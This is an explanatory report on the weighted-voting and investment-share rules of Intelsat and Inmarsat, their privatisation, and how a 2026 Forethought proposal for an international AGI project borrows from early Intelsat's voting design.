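The Soviet Union had made a point of giving every country one vote in Intersputnik, but it accepted weighted votes in Inmarsat. This suggests that it had objected less to weighting than to American control and the tiny vote it would have had in Intelsat. In 1972, the CIA had similarly attributed the Soviet refusal to join Intelsat to excessive American power there. The agency also doubted that equal votes meant much in Intersputnik, since only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets.

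The Soviet Union accepted the Convention on 13 March 1979, and Byelorussia and Ukraine followed on 29 March. A single Soviet enterprise, Morsvyazsputnik, signed the Operating Agreement for all three. They shared one entry on the list of investors, but each was a Party, so they had three votes in the Assembly.

### The opening list and the last Council seat

The annex to the *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) gives the shares that members were to hold until there was enough traffic to measure.

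| Member | Opening share in the annex (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 17.00 |
| Britain | 12.00 |
| Soviet Union, Byelorussia and Ukraine | 11.00 |
| Norway | 9.50 |
| Japan | 8.45 |
| Italy | 4.37 |
| France, West Germany, Greece and the Netherlands | 3.50 each |
| Canada | 3.20 |
| Spain | 2.50 |
| Sweden | 2.30 |
| Denmark | 2.10 |
| Australia and India | 2.00 each |
| Brazil | 1.50 |
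| Kuwait and Poland | 1.48 each |
| 21 other countries | 6.57 together |

The figures add up to 101.45, and the annex required Inmarsat to scale them to 100 when the agreement took effect. Shares depended more on shipping than on the size of a country's economy. Norway had a larger share than Japan, and Greece had as much as France.

Some of the investment shares were set by bargaining. Eighteen Council seats went to the largest investors, and Brazil was seventeenth, so Kuwait and Poland were competing for the last one. The negotiators gave them identical shares. Article 13 of the Convention gave seats to all tied members, even if that took the Council above its normal 22. *International Conference on the Establishment of an International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), a reprint of the Convention with notes, describes this as a compromise.

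The compromise was fragile, because smaller investors could combine their shares to claim a seat. Argentina and Belgium had 0.75 per cent each, so together they could have taken the eighteenth place from both Kuwait and Poland with 1.50 per cent. Poland could also have broken the tie and pushed Kuwait out by forming a group with a neighbour.

The list also affected whether Inmarsat would exist. The Convention could take effect only after states with 95 per cent of the initial shares had joined, and it would lapse if that had not happened by 3 September 1979. Each of the five largest investors had more than 5 per cent, so any of them could have blocked the Convention by staying out. The negotiators limited that power by allowing signatories to accept larger opening shares if the agreements were not in force after two years.

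Members must have relied on this provision. The Convention took effect on 16 July 1979, sixty days after Canada signed and seven weeks before the deadline. The fifteen states that had joined by the day Canada signed accounted for only 71.7 of the 101.45 points on the original list, well short of 95 per cent. They must have taken over nearly a quarter of the total from countries that had not yet joined, so the annex is a poor guide to members' actual shares when Inmarsat began.

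Italy objected to this possibility when it signed in June 1978. It wanted its full 4.37 per cent and declared that it would regard any earlier acquisition of its share as illegal. It dropped the declaration when it ratified the Convention in July 1979.

### Who sat on the Council and how it decided

The Council had eighteen seats for the largest investors and four that the Assembly filled by election, regardless of the candidates' investment. In these elections, the Assembly had to consider geographical balance and the interests of developing countries. Small investors from one region could claim a seat in Intelsat by forming a group, but in Inmarsat they needed the votes of governments. An elected member served until the next ordinary meeting of the Assembly, normally two years later, and also represented any other Signatory in its region that agreed to this.

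Egypt's delegate told the 1975 conference that the organisation should not be a "rich man's club". But the United States delegate argued that if the Assembly had full power over broad policy, it might take over the Council's work.

The Assembly remained mostly advisory on business matters, and Inmarsat had no equivalent of Intelsat's Meeting of Signatories, where all the investors had equal votes. The Council itself set the capital ceiling and the rules for earth stations. An investor without a Council seat had to rely on another Council member to represent it, or on its government in the Assembly.

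If Inmarsat's Council could not agree unanimously, Article 14 required a proposal to have the support of a majority of all representatives, who together held at least two-thirds of the votes on the Council. In Intelsat, the support of all but three Governors was enough, whatever their share of the votes.

The shares in the annex illustrate the difference, assuming that every member had a representative on the Council. If the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had opposed a new satellite contract that the other nineteen representatives supported, the three would have had 40 of the 101.45 votes. The supporters would have had 61.45, short of the 67.6 they needed, and the contract would have failed. In Intelsat, the support of nineteen out of twenty-two representatives would have been enough to approve it.

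On the same figures, no two members could have blocked a decision, which took more than 33.8 votes. The United States and Britain had 29 between them and could have blocked one with the support of the Soviet Union, Norway or Japan. The Soviet group, together with Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Cuba, had 13.9, so the Soviet Union had joined an organisation in which it could not block a decision even with all these allies.

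Smaller investors could still block a proposal if enough of them opposed it. The eight largest investors had two-thirds of the votes but would have needed at least four more representatives to make a majority of the representatives.

The texts do not explain why the negotiators left out the head-count rule. Inmarsat needed it less than Intelsat did, because its largest opening share was far below a third.

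### The 25 per cent limit

No representative could normally cast more than 25 per cent of the votes on behalf of one Signatory. A member with a larger investment share had to choose whether to offer the excess to other members. The table shows what would have happened to a member with 30 per cent.

| What the member and the others do | Its investment | Its votes | What the others get |
|---|---|---|---|
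| It offers 5 points, and the others buy them all | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 points of investment and votes, for the buyers |
| It offers 5 points, and the others buy 2 | 28 per cent | 28 per cent | 2 points of investment and votes, for the buyers |
| It offers 5 points, and nobody buys | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | Nothing |
| It refuses to offer any | 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 points of votes, divided equally among them |

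If the member refused to sell its excess investment, the other representatives got its excess votes without paying anything. On a Council of 22, each of the other 21 received 0.24 of a percentage point. If the member offered the excess for sale, the others could reduce its votes only by buying that investment, at book price as in Intelsat.

A member that cared about influence would therefore have done best to offer its excess and hope that nobody wanted it. Refusing to offer it made sense only if the member valued the return on the extra capital more than the extra votes. No buyer could go above 25 per cent this way, so one dominant member's shares could not simply pass to another.

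This limit was lower than Intelsat's 40 per cent but easier to exceed. A member with 35 per cent that offered its excess and found no buyers would have kept all its votes. It could then have blocked any important decision alone, which no member of Intelsat could do after 1973.

In 1996, GAO put the American share of Inmarsat, held by Comsat, at 23 per cent, just under the limit. By then Comsat held a larger share of Inmarsat than of Intelsat, although its initial share had been much smaller in Inmarsat.

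### Whose traffic was it?

Intelsat measured each Signatory's use by the charges it owed. That would have worked badly at sea, because a ship may be registered in one country while the person on the other end of the call is in another. Article V of Inmarsat's Operating Agreement split each call's charges equally. Half counted as use by the flag state, the country under whose authority the ship sailed, and half as use by the country on land where the call began or ended.

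For example, a $20 call from a Norwegian ship to Tokyo counted as $10 of use by Norway and $10 by Japan. If the ship called Oslo instead, the whole $20 counted as use by Norway. The location of the earth station that handled the call made no difference.

This rule could give large shares to countries that did not want them. Many shipowners register vessels in a country where they do little other business, and most of those ships' calls go to other countries. The country's Signatory would have had to invest heavily in a system that its residents hardly used.

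The negotiators therefore allowed a Signatory to apply for a smaller share if the ship part of its use was more than twenty times the land part. The Council would then base its share on only twice the land part, or set it at 0.1 per cent if that was higher.

Suppose all the Signatories' charges came to $50 million a year, and ships registered in one small country accounted for $8 million of calls. The country's ship part was half of this, $4 million. Its land part was only $100,000, because few ships called anyone there. The next table compares the country's position with and without the relief. The capital figures assume that members had put in the full $200 million that the initial ceiling allowed.

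| | Full share | With relief |
|---|---|---|
| Use credited to the country | $4.1 million | $200,000 |
| Investment share | 8.2 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Capital it had to provide | $16.4 million | $800,000 |
| Votes, if it had a Council seat | 8.2 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

With the full share, the country would have been one of the most powerful members of the Council. It would also have had to invest $16.4 million and pay 8.2 per cent of any claim that insurance did not cover. Investors were due a return on their capital, as in Intelsat, but a small country might still have had better uses for the money. With the relief, however, the country would probably have lost its automatic Council seat.

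The relief was voluntary, so a government that wanted influence could keep its full share. It also began abruptly. A country with a land part of $100,000 and a ship part of $1.9 million had a ratio of 19 to 1 and a share of 4 per cent, with no right to relief. If its ship part rose to $2.1 million, it could cut its share from 4.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A country just below the threshold could still ask for a smaller share, but only if other members took up the whole reduction.

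Liberia was probably one of the countries the negotiators had in mind. *The International Maritime Satellite Organization* names it first among 32 nations with large merchant ships. But its opening share in the annex was 0.10 per cent, the same as the minimum under the relief rule and less than landlocked Switzerland's 0.25 per cent.

When Inmarsat later extended its services to aircraft and land mobile stations, the members kept the formula. Under the *Amendments to the Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*, these counted in the same way as ships, and the threshold stayed at twenty to one.

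### Slower changes in shares

Intelsat first recalculated its investment shares about a year after its permanent agreements took effect. Inmarsat had to wait between two and three years after service began in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and then recalculate its shares based on use over the preceding year. After that, it recalculated them annually.

The delay made sense for a new service because ships had to install equipment before they could use Inmarsat, and the first few to do so could have distorted the shares. Intelsat, by contrast, had years of traffic records by 1973. But the delay also meant that members paid for the early system according to the opening list. If they had to contribute more than half of the capital ceiling in one year during this period, the Council had to consider borrowing or other arrangements to let them pay in instalments.

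Even after the first recalculation, a share could not follow traffic immediately, because in one step it could rise by no more than half of the member's "initial share" or fall by no more than half of its "current share". If "initial share" means the one a member started with, as the different wording suggests, a member that began with 4 per cent could gain at most 2 points a year. If its traffic then justified 10 per cent, its share would have risen to 6, then 8, then 10. If a member had 8 per cent but its traffic justified only 1 per cent, its share would have fallen to 4, then 2, then 1.

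These limits protected members from a sudden demand for capital, but they also let countries keep votes that their traffic no longer justified. The limits were hardest on small members that grew quickly. A member that started at the minimum share of 0.05 per cent was entitled to gain only 0.025 percentage points a year.

Such a member could ask for more if shares were left over, for example because the relief rule or the limits had kept another member's share down. The Council first offered the leftover shares to members that wanted to invest more, and each could increase its current share by up to half. It then divided the rest among all the members in proportion to their shares, within the same yearly limits.

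### The three sets of rules compared

| Question | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 | Inmarsat, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determined a member's share? | A negotiated quota | Measured use, recalculated every year | A negotiated list, then measured use, recalculated every year |
| Whose use counted? | Nobody's | The Signatory that owed the charge | Half the ship's flag state, half the country on land |
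| What was the largest opening vote? | 61 per cent | No more than 40 per cent | 17 per cent in the annex |
| Was there a limit on one member's vote? | No | 40 per cent | 25 per cent, unless it offered the excess and nobody bought it |
| Who sat on the governing body? | Members or groups with at least 1.5 per cent | About twenty Governors chosen by share, and up to five for regions | Eighteen representatives chosen by share and four elected by governments |
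| What did an important decision need? | The largest member's votes plus 12.5, or in some cases 8.5 | Four Governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors | A majority of representatives with two-thirds of the votes |
| Could one member block it? | Yes, the United States | No | Only with more than a third of the votes |
| How quickly could shares change? | Mainly when members joined or left | In full each year | Within the 50 per cent limits each year |
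| Who managed the satellites? | Comsat | Comsat under contract, then a Director General | A Director General from the start |

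## How well did share voting work, and why did members give it up?

Intelsat's members governed it by investment share for 37 years, during which they built a worldwide system and membership grew from 19 countries to more than 140. They gave up share voting because competitors were taking the busiest routes, the United States pressed for private companies, and many Signatories owned cables or satellites that competed with Intelsat. The voting rules contributed mainly by letting a member move its traffic elsewhere with little loss.

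### Did unanimous decisions mean that members agreed?

The Interim Committee, and later the Board of Governors, made most decisions unanimously. Members had a tradition of consensus and put strong pressure on anyone who held out against the majority. They could take legal disputes to binding arbitration, but by the mid-1980s none had done so.

Members can bargain before a vote that is recorded as unanimous. Suppose that in 1966 Comsat wanted to approve an earth station and Italy objected. Comsat could win the vote alone, so Italy would do better to ask for a small change beforehand and then vote yes than to vote no. On the fourteen listed matters, Comsat needed other members' votes, so they could ask for more. In both cases, the minutes would show a unanimous decision.

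The long dispute over the 1971 rules suggests that members bargained with the voting weights in mind. Governments negotiated from February 1969 to May 1971 over terms that included the size of the American vote and who could block a decision. They would have had little reason to argue about votes if they had expected to agree on everything. But all the investors earned a return from the same satellites, so they also had interests in common. Members probably agreed on many technical decisions and bargained over the more divisive ones.

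Contracts were among the issues that divided Intelsat's members, who were still arguing about procurement in the 1980s. The heaviest users had the most influence over the Board's choice of satellite designs, and so over what Intelsat bought.

The Board also clashed with its largest investor over competitors. In about 1986 the American company PanAmSat wanted to link the United States and Peru with its own satellite. Both governments offered Intelsat data on the five transponders (relay channels) that would connect their countries, but Intelsat's staff wanted data on all 24. The Board overwhelmingly rejected the two governments' position, so a few more points of American voting weight would not have changed the result.

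A second clash came shortly before privatisation, over a bill in the US Congress. SpaceNews reported that the Board took steps to call an emergency meeting of the 143 member states and to set up an arbitration tribunal on whether the bill violated American treaty obligations. If the bill did violate them and the US government took no action, the United States might face expulsion. Comsat alone could not have stopped the Board, because the 1971 rules gave no member a veto, and each government would have had one vote on expulsion.

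### What the system achieved

Intelsat had covered the globe by 1969, and it kept growing after the American majority ended. By the mid-1990s it had 135 member countries, and about 220 countries, territories and other entities used its satellites, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996), a collection of papers on competition policy. Intelsat had 24 satellites in service and said it carried more than half of all international telephone calls and nearly all television broadcasts across the oceans.

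The effect on prices is harder to judge, because Intelsat set only the wholesale price. European telephone companies bought circuits for less than $400 a month and resold them for more than $6,000. In the United States, the retail price was three times what carriers paid Comsat. Part of these mark-ups covered other costs. The OECD put the satellites at less than a tenth of the total cost of a satellite service, with most of the rest on the ground. At that ratio, a service using a $400 circuit could have cost $4,000 or more to provide. Even if Intelsat had halved its charge and the telephone company had passed on all of the saving, a $6,000 retail price would have fallen by only about 3 per cent.

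Poorer countries benefited from the rule that everyone paid the same rate for the same type of use, regardless of how many circuits they had. Forethought says that prices in developing countries would otherwise have been much higher. Intelsat also carried domestic traffic in almost 30 countries, some of which had few land lines. But callers in poor countries bought the service from local telephone companies, often monopolies, and Intelsat did not control what those companies charged.

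Members had less success in using their investment to win contracts for their industries. Article XIII of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* dropped the 1964 rule that linked contracts to quotas. Intelsat now had to award contracts to the bidder with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If bids tied, it had to choose in a way that would "stimulate, in the interests of INTELSAT, world-wide competition". American companies, including Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace, led the work on the main series of satellites into the 1980s, with European firms as subcontractors.

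### Intersputnik: equal votes and few members

The Soviet-led Intersputnik gave every member state one vote. Under Article 12 of its founding agreement, as amended in 1996, its governing Board must seek unanimity and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Members contribute to a common capital fund, but Intersputnik states that a country's share of the capital does not affect its vote. The CIA described equal voting there in 1972, so the rule goes back to the organization's beginning.

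A member that disagreed with a decision had to accept it or leave. Changes to the organisation's structure or main goals needed every member's consent, so even the smallest member could veto them.

Equal votes did not give Intersputnik's members equal control over the satellites. Under the agreement, the Soviet Union was to provide channels on its own satellites free of charge until the end of 1973. Members would then lease channels on satellites owned by individual members. Intersputnik would own or rent satellites itself only when members thought it worthwhile.

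Intersputnik, which gave its members equal votes, stayed small while Intelsat grew. Equal votes were evidently not enough to attract countries that made more calls to Western Europe and North America than to Moscow. This suggests that most governments cared more about whom they could reach than about the size of their vote. It does not prove that weighted voting was better, because the two organisations also differed in technology, politics and the traffic they could offer.

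### Members could build rival systems

Article XIV of the Intelsat treaty let members set up their own satellites after consulting the organisation. The topics they had to discuss depended on the satellites' purpose.

| Purpose of the separate system | Whom the member had to consult | What the recommendation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public service | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
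| International public service | Assembly of Parties, through the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and direct links between members |
| Specialized services, such as weather research | Assembly of Parties, through the Board | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

The Assembly or the Board then had six months to make a recommendation. The OECD says Intelsat could "in principle" block a system it found harmful, but Article XIV provides only for recommendations. The Assembly might have argued that a member that ignored a recommendation had breached its general duty to act in line with the treaty's principles, which included the aim of a single global system. It could then have voted to expel the member, but expelling a large user would have meant losing its traffic too.

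Intelsat could still cause delay, because in practice the six months began only when the applicant had supplied all the relevant information. This is why the number of transponders mattered to PanAmSat. The company later told investors that obtaining licences and approvals, including Intelsat's, took significant time and expense.

Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat followed in the 1980s. They took domestic and regional traffic from Intelsat, for which its worldwide reach was least useful.

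In November 1984 President Reagan decided that international satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the American national interest, a decision the 1962 Act allowed. In 1985 the FCC ruled that new companies could sell capacity to broadcasters and businesses but could not connect to the public telephone network, which was Intelsat's main source of revenue. PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988.

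The table, based on OECD figures, shows how different the two businesses still were several years later.

| Source of operating revenue (per cent) | Intelsat, 1992 | Intelsat, 1994 | PanAmSat, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public telephone services | 60.0 | 51.9 | 4 |
| Long-term leases of capacity | 25.9 | 34.9 | Not listed separately |
| Broadcasting | 5.1 | 4.1 | 61 |
| Private business networks | 6.6 | 6.0 | 35 |
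| Backup for broken cables | 2.4 | 3.1 | Not listed separately |

(Intelsat's long-term leases also carried some television and business traffic, so the table overstates the difference a little.)

The FCC's restriction kept rival satellites from competing for Intelsat's telephone revenue, but it did not restrict cables. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in December 1988. Cables suited heavy traffic between two fixed points, such as Intelsat's busiest telephone routes. Telephone services fell from 60 to 52 per cent of Intelsat's revenue in two years. Intelsat told investors that many routes would remain where cables were impossible or too expensive, or where telephone companies wanted a backup. Many of those routes carried little traffic.

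By 1995 Intelsat had begun to phase out its test for economic harm. It automatically cleared rival telephone systems below a certain size.

### Signatories that competed with Intelsat

A typical Signatory owned part of Intelsat, bought most of its country's satellite capacity and resold it at home. It usually ran the national telephone network and invested in Inmarsat or Eutelsat. Some Signatories had their own domestic satellites, and many had shares in undersea cables.

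A Signatory could therefore gain from a decision that hurt Intelsat. Suppose a telephone company with a 5 per cent investment share moved its calls to a cable that it partly owned. If Intelsat's profit fell by $10 million a year and the company gained $3 million from the cable, the company would bear only $500,000 of the lost profit. Its net gain would be $2.5 million, and the other investors would lose $9.5 million.

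The rules on shares made this easier, because the company would get back part of its capital after the next yearly calculation. It would also lose votes, but it needed them less once it had a cable.

Competition authorities worried about how this affected customers. The OECD pointed out that the same telephone companies helped manage several satellite systems that were supposed to compete for their business. In the United States, GAO reported that the institutional arrangements might hinder competition. The FCC, for example, helped instruct Comsat while also regulating its American competitors.

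Members tried smaller reforms first. In 1993 the Board let Signatories authorise other users in their countries to invest directly. Cable and Wireless, which had financed part of BT's share for Hong Kong without a vote, held a 3.66 per cent share by the end of 1994. Only one other company, Chilesat, had invested this way by then, with 0.17 per cent.

### How the two organisations became companies

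An Assembly task force on Intelsat's future reported in August 1995. The options under discussion ranged from allowing several Signatories per country to splitting Intelsat into several private companies. Members agreed that any new structure had to keep worldwide connections, universal service, quality and equal pricing while encouraging competition. These aims partly conflicted, because equal prices were hardest to maintain on routes where competitors could undercut them.

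Gleason, a Commerce Department official, testified in 1997 that the American government wanted a "pro-competitive restructuring" of Intelsat and Inmarsat.

Inmarsat changed first, in April 1999, when its members transferred the satellites and the business to a company based in London. They kept a small treaty organisation, now called IMSO, to make sure the company continued to carry distress calls from ships.

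In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act (the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act). It set conditions for privatising Intelsat and Inmarsat, including independence from the former Signatories and an end to legal immunities. It also required the FCC to restrict a company's access to the American market if the company did not meet them. This was probably the bill that had led Intelsat's Board to raise the possibility of expelling the United States. The expulsion never happened, and Intelsat could hardly have done without its largest market.

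Congress also wanted to keep control of the orbital positions. ITSO (2006), a petition by the treaty organisation that remained after privatisation, quotes a clause requiring the government to keep the United States responsible for registering Intelsat's positions internationally. The Board had considered France, Norway, Britain and the United States for this role. In November 2000 the Assembly gave most of it to the United States and a smaller part to Britain.

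In the final months, according to SpaceNews, 27 Governors still represented Intelsat's owners. On 18 July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites, along with customer contracts worth $5.8 billion, to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda.

Members' investment shares became ordinary shares in the company. A Signatory with 5 per cent of Intelsat received about 5 per cent of the new company, but its holding no longer changed with its use of the satellites. It could keep its shares after moving all its calls to cables, or sell them at whatever price a buyer would pay. Votes were still proportional to ownership, as in most companies, but members had given up the link between shares and use, along with the head count and the regional seats that protected small investors. In 2005 a group of private equity firms bought the company, ending the telephone companies' ownership.

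### Which cause mattered most?

Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation largely to rich countries' loss of interest in the old system. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the political reason for it, and the rule on equal prices had become expensive. A simple example shows the problem with prices. Suppose Intelsat had 80 circuits on busy routes that cost $100 each to provide and 20 on remote routes that cost $300. The total cost was $14,000, so a single price of $140 covered it. If a cable company then offered circuits on the busy routes for $110, Intelsat had two choices:

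- It could match the price everywhere. Its revenue would fall to $11,000 and it would lose $3,000.
- It could keep its price at $140 and lose the busy routes. The remote circuits would bring in $2,800 and cost $6,000.

A company free to price each route separately could have charged $110 on the busy routes and $300 on the remote ones. Intelsat had to charge equal prices, but only within each type of use, and in the mid-1980s members were already discussing narrower types that would let it meet competition. Equal pricing made competition more damaging, but would have caused little trouble without competitors.

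Much of the telephone traffic that Intelsat lost went to fibre-optic cables. Cables cannot reach ships at sea, so they do not explain why Inmarsat privatised first. The threat to Inmarsat came from planned private satellite networks for mobile telephones, such as Iridium. Both organisations therefore had reason to want the freedom of a private company.

American policy affected both organisations and probably determined the timing and terms of Intelsat's privatisation. But the ORBIT Act cannot have caused Inmarsat's privatisation, which came eleven months before the Act, and Intelsat's members had been studying the idea since at least 1995. Eutelsat, a European organisation with no American member, also privatised its business in 2001. Many governments were opening their telephone markets at the time, so Intelsat would probably have privatised even without the Act, though perhaps later and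 on terms that suited the Signatories better.

The voting system looks like the weakest of the four causes. Inmarsat had a lower cap and no head-count rule, and it privatised anyway. Intelsat's Board was still ordering satellites in the 1990s, with nine launches expected in the two years after 1994, so the rules had not stopped it from making decisions. Their main fault was that they gave control to telephone companies but let those companies withdraw their traffic and capital at little cost. This did no great harm until cables and private satellites became serious competitors, which the members with the most votes were often best placed to use.

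### What remains in 2026

The treaty between the states survived privatisation. The organisation it created is now called ITSO, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, and owns no satellites. According to ITSO (2026), it has 149 member states, which pay no contributions. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, however much it uses the satellites.

ITSO supervises three promises that Intelsat made in 2001: to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, to serve "lifeline" customers in countries that depend on its satellites, and to give everyone access without discrimination. A public services agreement between ITSO and the company sets out these duties. Intelsat's Director General signed it for both sides, because he was about to become the company's chief executive.

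ITSO has also had difficulty protecting the orbital positions and radio frequencies that its members acquired before 2001. In 2007 the Assembly approved an amendment requiring any operator that took over unused frequencies to accept the same public duties. The amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and took effect only in January 2017, according to ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018). By then two positions had been lost. The United States had asked to cancel the frequencies for the second four days before the amendment took effect.

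The company's finances caused another dispute. In 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the competitor that its Board had resisted twenty years earlier. ITSO warned that debt from the purchase could bankrupt Intelsat and keep it from meeting its public duties, but the FCC called the concern "largely speculative". In 2008, however, the FCC agreed that no company could count as Intelsat's successor unless it took on those duties. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020.

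In April 2024 SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion. ITSO was supposed to supervise Intelsat but also depended on it for funding. ITSO told the FCC that Intelsat had not given it enough money in recent years, according to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024).

The FCC approved SES's takeover of Intelsat on 11 July 2025, according to ITSO's *FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat* (2025), and SES completed it six days later. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) records the FCC's finding that Intelsat's public duties and licence conditions had not changed. SES has since signed a multi-year funding agreement with ITSO, which says this relationship is better than the one it had with Intelsat.

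The public services agreement may change. A working group asked the Director General to identify possible improvements for the members to consider at their next Assembly, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026). ITSO scheduled that meeting for 30 September to 2 October 2026.

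## How do proposals for an international AI project use the Intelsat voting rules?

Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat focuses on the early years, when the United States held a majority, and only briefly covers the competition and privatisation that followed. The plan for an AI project that Forethought published in January 2026 is also closer to Intelsat's 1964 rules than to its 1971 rules. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and this share would not shrink when new members joined. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, which the United States might at first hold by itself, depending on how the project counted votes.

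### Why Forethought chose early Intelsat

The report examines how several governments might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so it considers Intelsat a useful model alongside the Manhattan Project, which was military, and CERN, which is scientific. Forethought does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model.

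One of the three features of early Intelsat that Forethought recommends is a small group of founders, because a few allies can agree faster and share sensitive technology more easily. Others could join later with less access to the technology. Forethought acknowledges that a small group has a drawback, since including China and other competitors might reduce the danger of an AI race or a war.

Another feature is an interim agreement, which lets governments postpone their hardest disagreements. It helped the founders set up Intelsat within two years of the Communications Satellite Act. American negotiators, whose technological lead was greatest at that stage, wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. Forethought thinks the United States might again give up later influence for control over early decisions, though not if it expected its lead to grow.

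The last feature is weighted voting, with supermajorities required for important decisions. The United States would control most decisions but need allies for the important ones.

The interim agreement supports the claim about speed, but the permanent one took four years to negotiate and bring into force. Members also made an important decision during the interim years, when they chose the type of satellite. Forethought itself says that American influence mattered less to Washington after those early choices. If the same were true of AI, a promise to renegotiate later would be worth less to the allies.

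The report does not settle which countries should belong to an international AI project, what should determine their votes, or which decisions should need a supermajority. It also leaves open how members should share the benefits, which technologies they should spread or restrict, and whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive lead. It does not argue that an international project is desirable.

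### The 2026 plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a specific plan and a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation it calls "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States makes the rest.

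The plan names nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced computer chips. Taiwan is important too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China and Taiwan could join later.

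| Who would hold the equity | Per cent | Would they vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15 together | Yes |
| Later members, including companies and individuals | 23 | Countries only |
| Non-member countries in good standing | 10 | Apparently not |

A country would be in good standing if it had not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. These countries would receive 10 per cent of the equity as a benefit, half divided equally and half by population. The draft treats influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership, so this equity probably carries no votes.

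The founders would invest and vote in proportion to their equity. This resembles Intelsat in both periods, but the plan's percentages are negotiated, like the quotas of 1964, rather than calculated each year from use.

| Question | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 | Forethought's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determined votes? | Negotiated quotas | Investment based on use | Negotiated equity |
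| How large was the American vote at the start? | 61 per cent | No more than 40 per cent | 52 per cent of equity |
| How much could newcomers take? | 17 per cent, taken from everyone | No fixed limit | 23 per cent, set aside in advance |
| What did an ordinary decision need? | A majority | Four Governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors | A majority |
| What did an important decision need? | The largest member's votes plus 12.5, or sometimes 8.5 | The same as an ordinary one | Two-thirds, perhaps with a second test |
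| Could the United States block one alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who got a seat? | Members or groups with 1.5 per cent | About twenty Governors by share, and up to five for regions | Countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment |
| Who did the technical work? | Comsat as manager, with contractors | Comsat until about 1979, then Intelsat with contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
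| Could members build a rival? | Not under the interim terms, by Forethought's account | Yes, after consultation | Not above a set size without approval |

Small investors would lose some protection, because the new plan has no rule that lets them share a seat. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent and get a seat. But if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well below 1 per cent and might not get a seat, even though it was a founder.

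### What the majority could decide alone

Under the draft treaty, the United States would need other votes for nine kinds of major decision:

- which company develops the AI, and whether a private company may own or sell the results
- limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that allow anyone who has them to run it
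- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of its rules

Members would also need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on the safety conditions for developing more capable models.

This list gives the allies influence over matters that had no equivalent in satellite communications, but it omits several decisions they could block in 1964. Intelsat's members needed more than the American vote to approve the main parts of the budget, set charges or call for additional money. Forethought's proposal leaves these to a simple majority, so the United States could decide how much the project spent and charged.

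The rule on outside training has a similar gap. Members could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations only if the project approved and oversight confirmed that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. This approval is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could let an American company train such a model outside the project over the objections of every ally, as long as the company accepted the oversight.

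The 1964 negotiators also planned for deadlock by lowering the required margin on some decisions after 60 days. Forethought's plan has no such rule. If the members could not agree to deploy a model, it would stay undeployed, but the majority could keep funding its successor's training unless the safety policy prevented it.

### How safe would a 52 per cent majority be?

The American position would be stronger than a comparison of the 52 per cent with the 61 per cent of 1964 suggests. Under the old rule, newcomers reduced every member's quota in proportion. A member that started with 61 per cent would keep its majority until newcomers held 18 per cent (1 − 50/61), while one that started with 52 per cent would lose it once they held 3.8 per cent (1 − 50/52).

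| Newcomers' total share | Largest member, starting at 61 per cent | Largest member, starting at 52 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| 3.8 | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 54.9 | 46.8 |
| 17 | 50.6 | 43.2 |
| 23 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

The 17 per cent limit on newcomers in 1964 was just low enough to keep a 61 per cent quota above half. Neither that limit nor the 23 per cent that Forethought offers to later members would keep a 52 per cent quota above half.

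The draft treaty instead protects the majority by reserving 23 per cent of the equity for new members from the start, so they take nothing from the founders. The American share stays at 52 per cent however many countries join. Changing the percentages would presumably require an amendment, which the United States could block.

Forethought's plan should therefore be compared with Intelsat after newcomers had taken all the quota open to them. The United States would then have held 50.6 per cent, the other founders 32.4 per cent and the newcomers 17 per cent. Forethought's plan would give the other founders only 15 per cent, less than half the share guaranteed to their counterparts in Intelsat. The United States would have slightly more than its Intelsat minimum.

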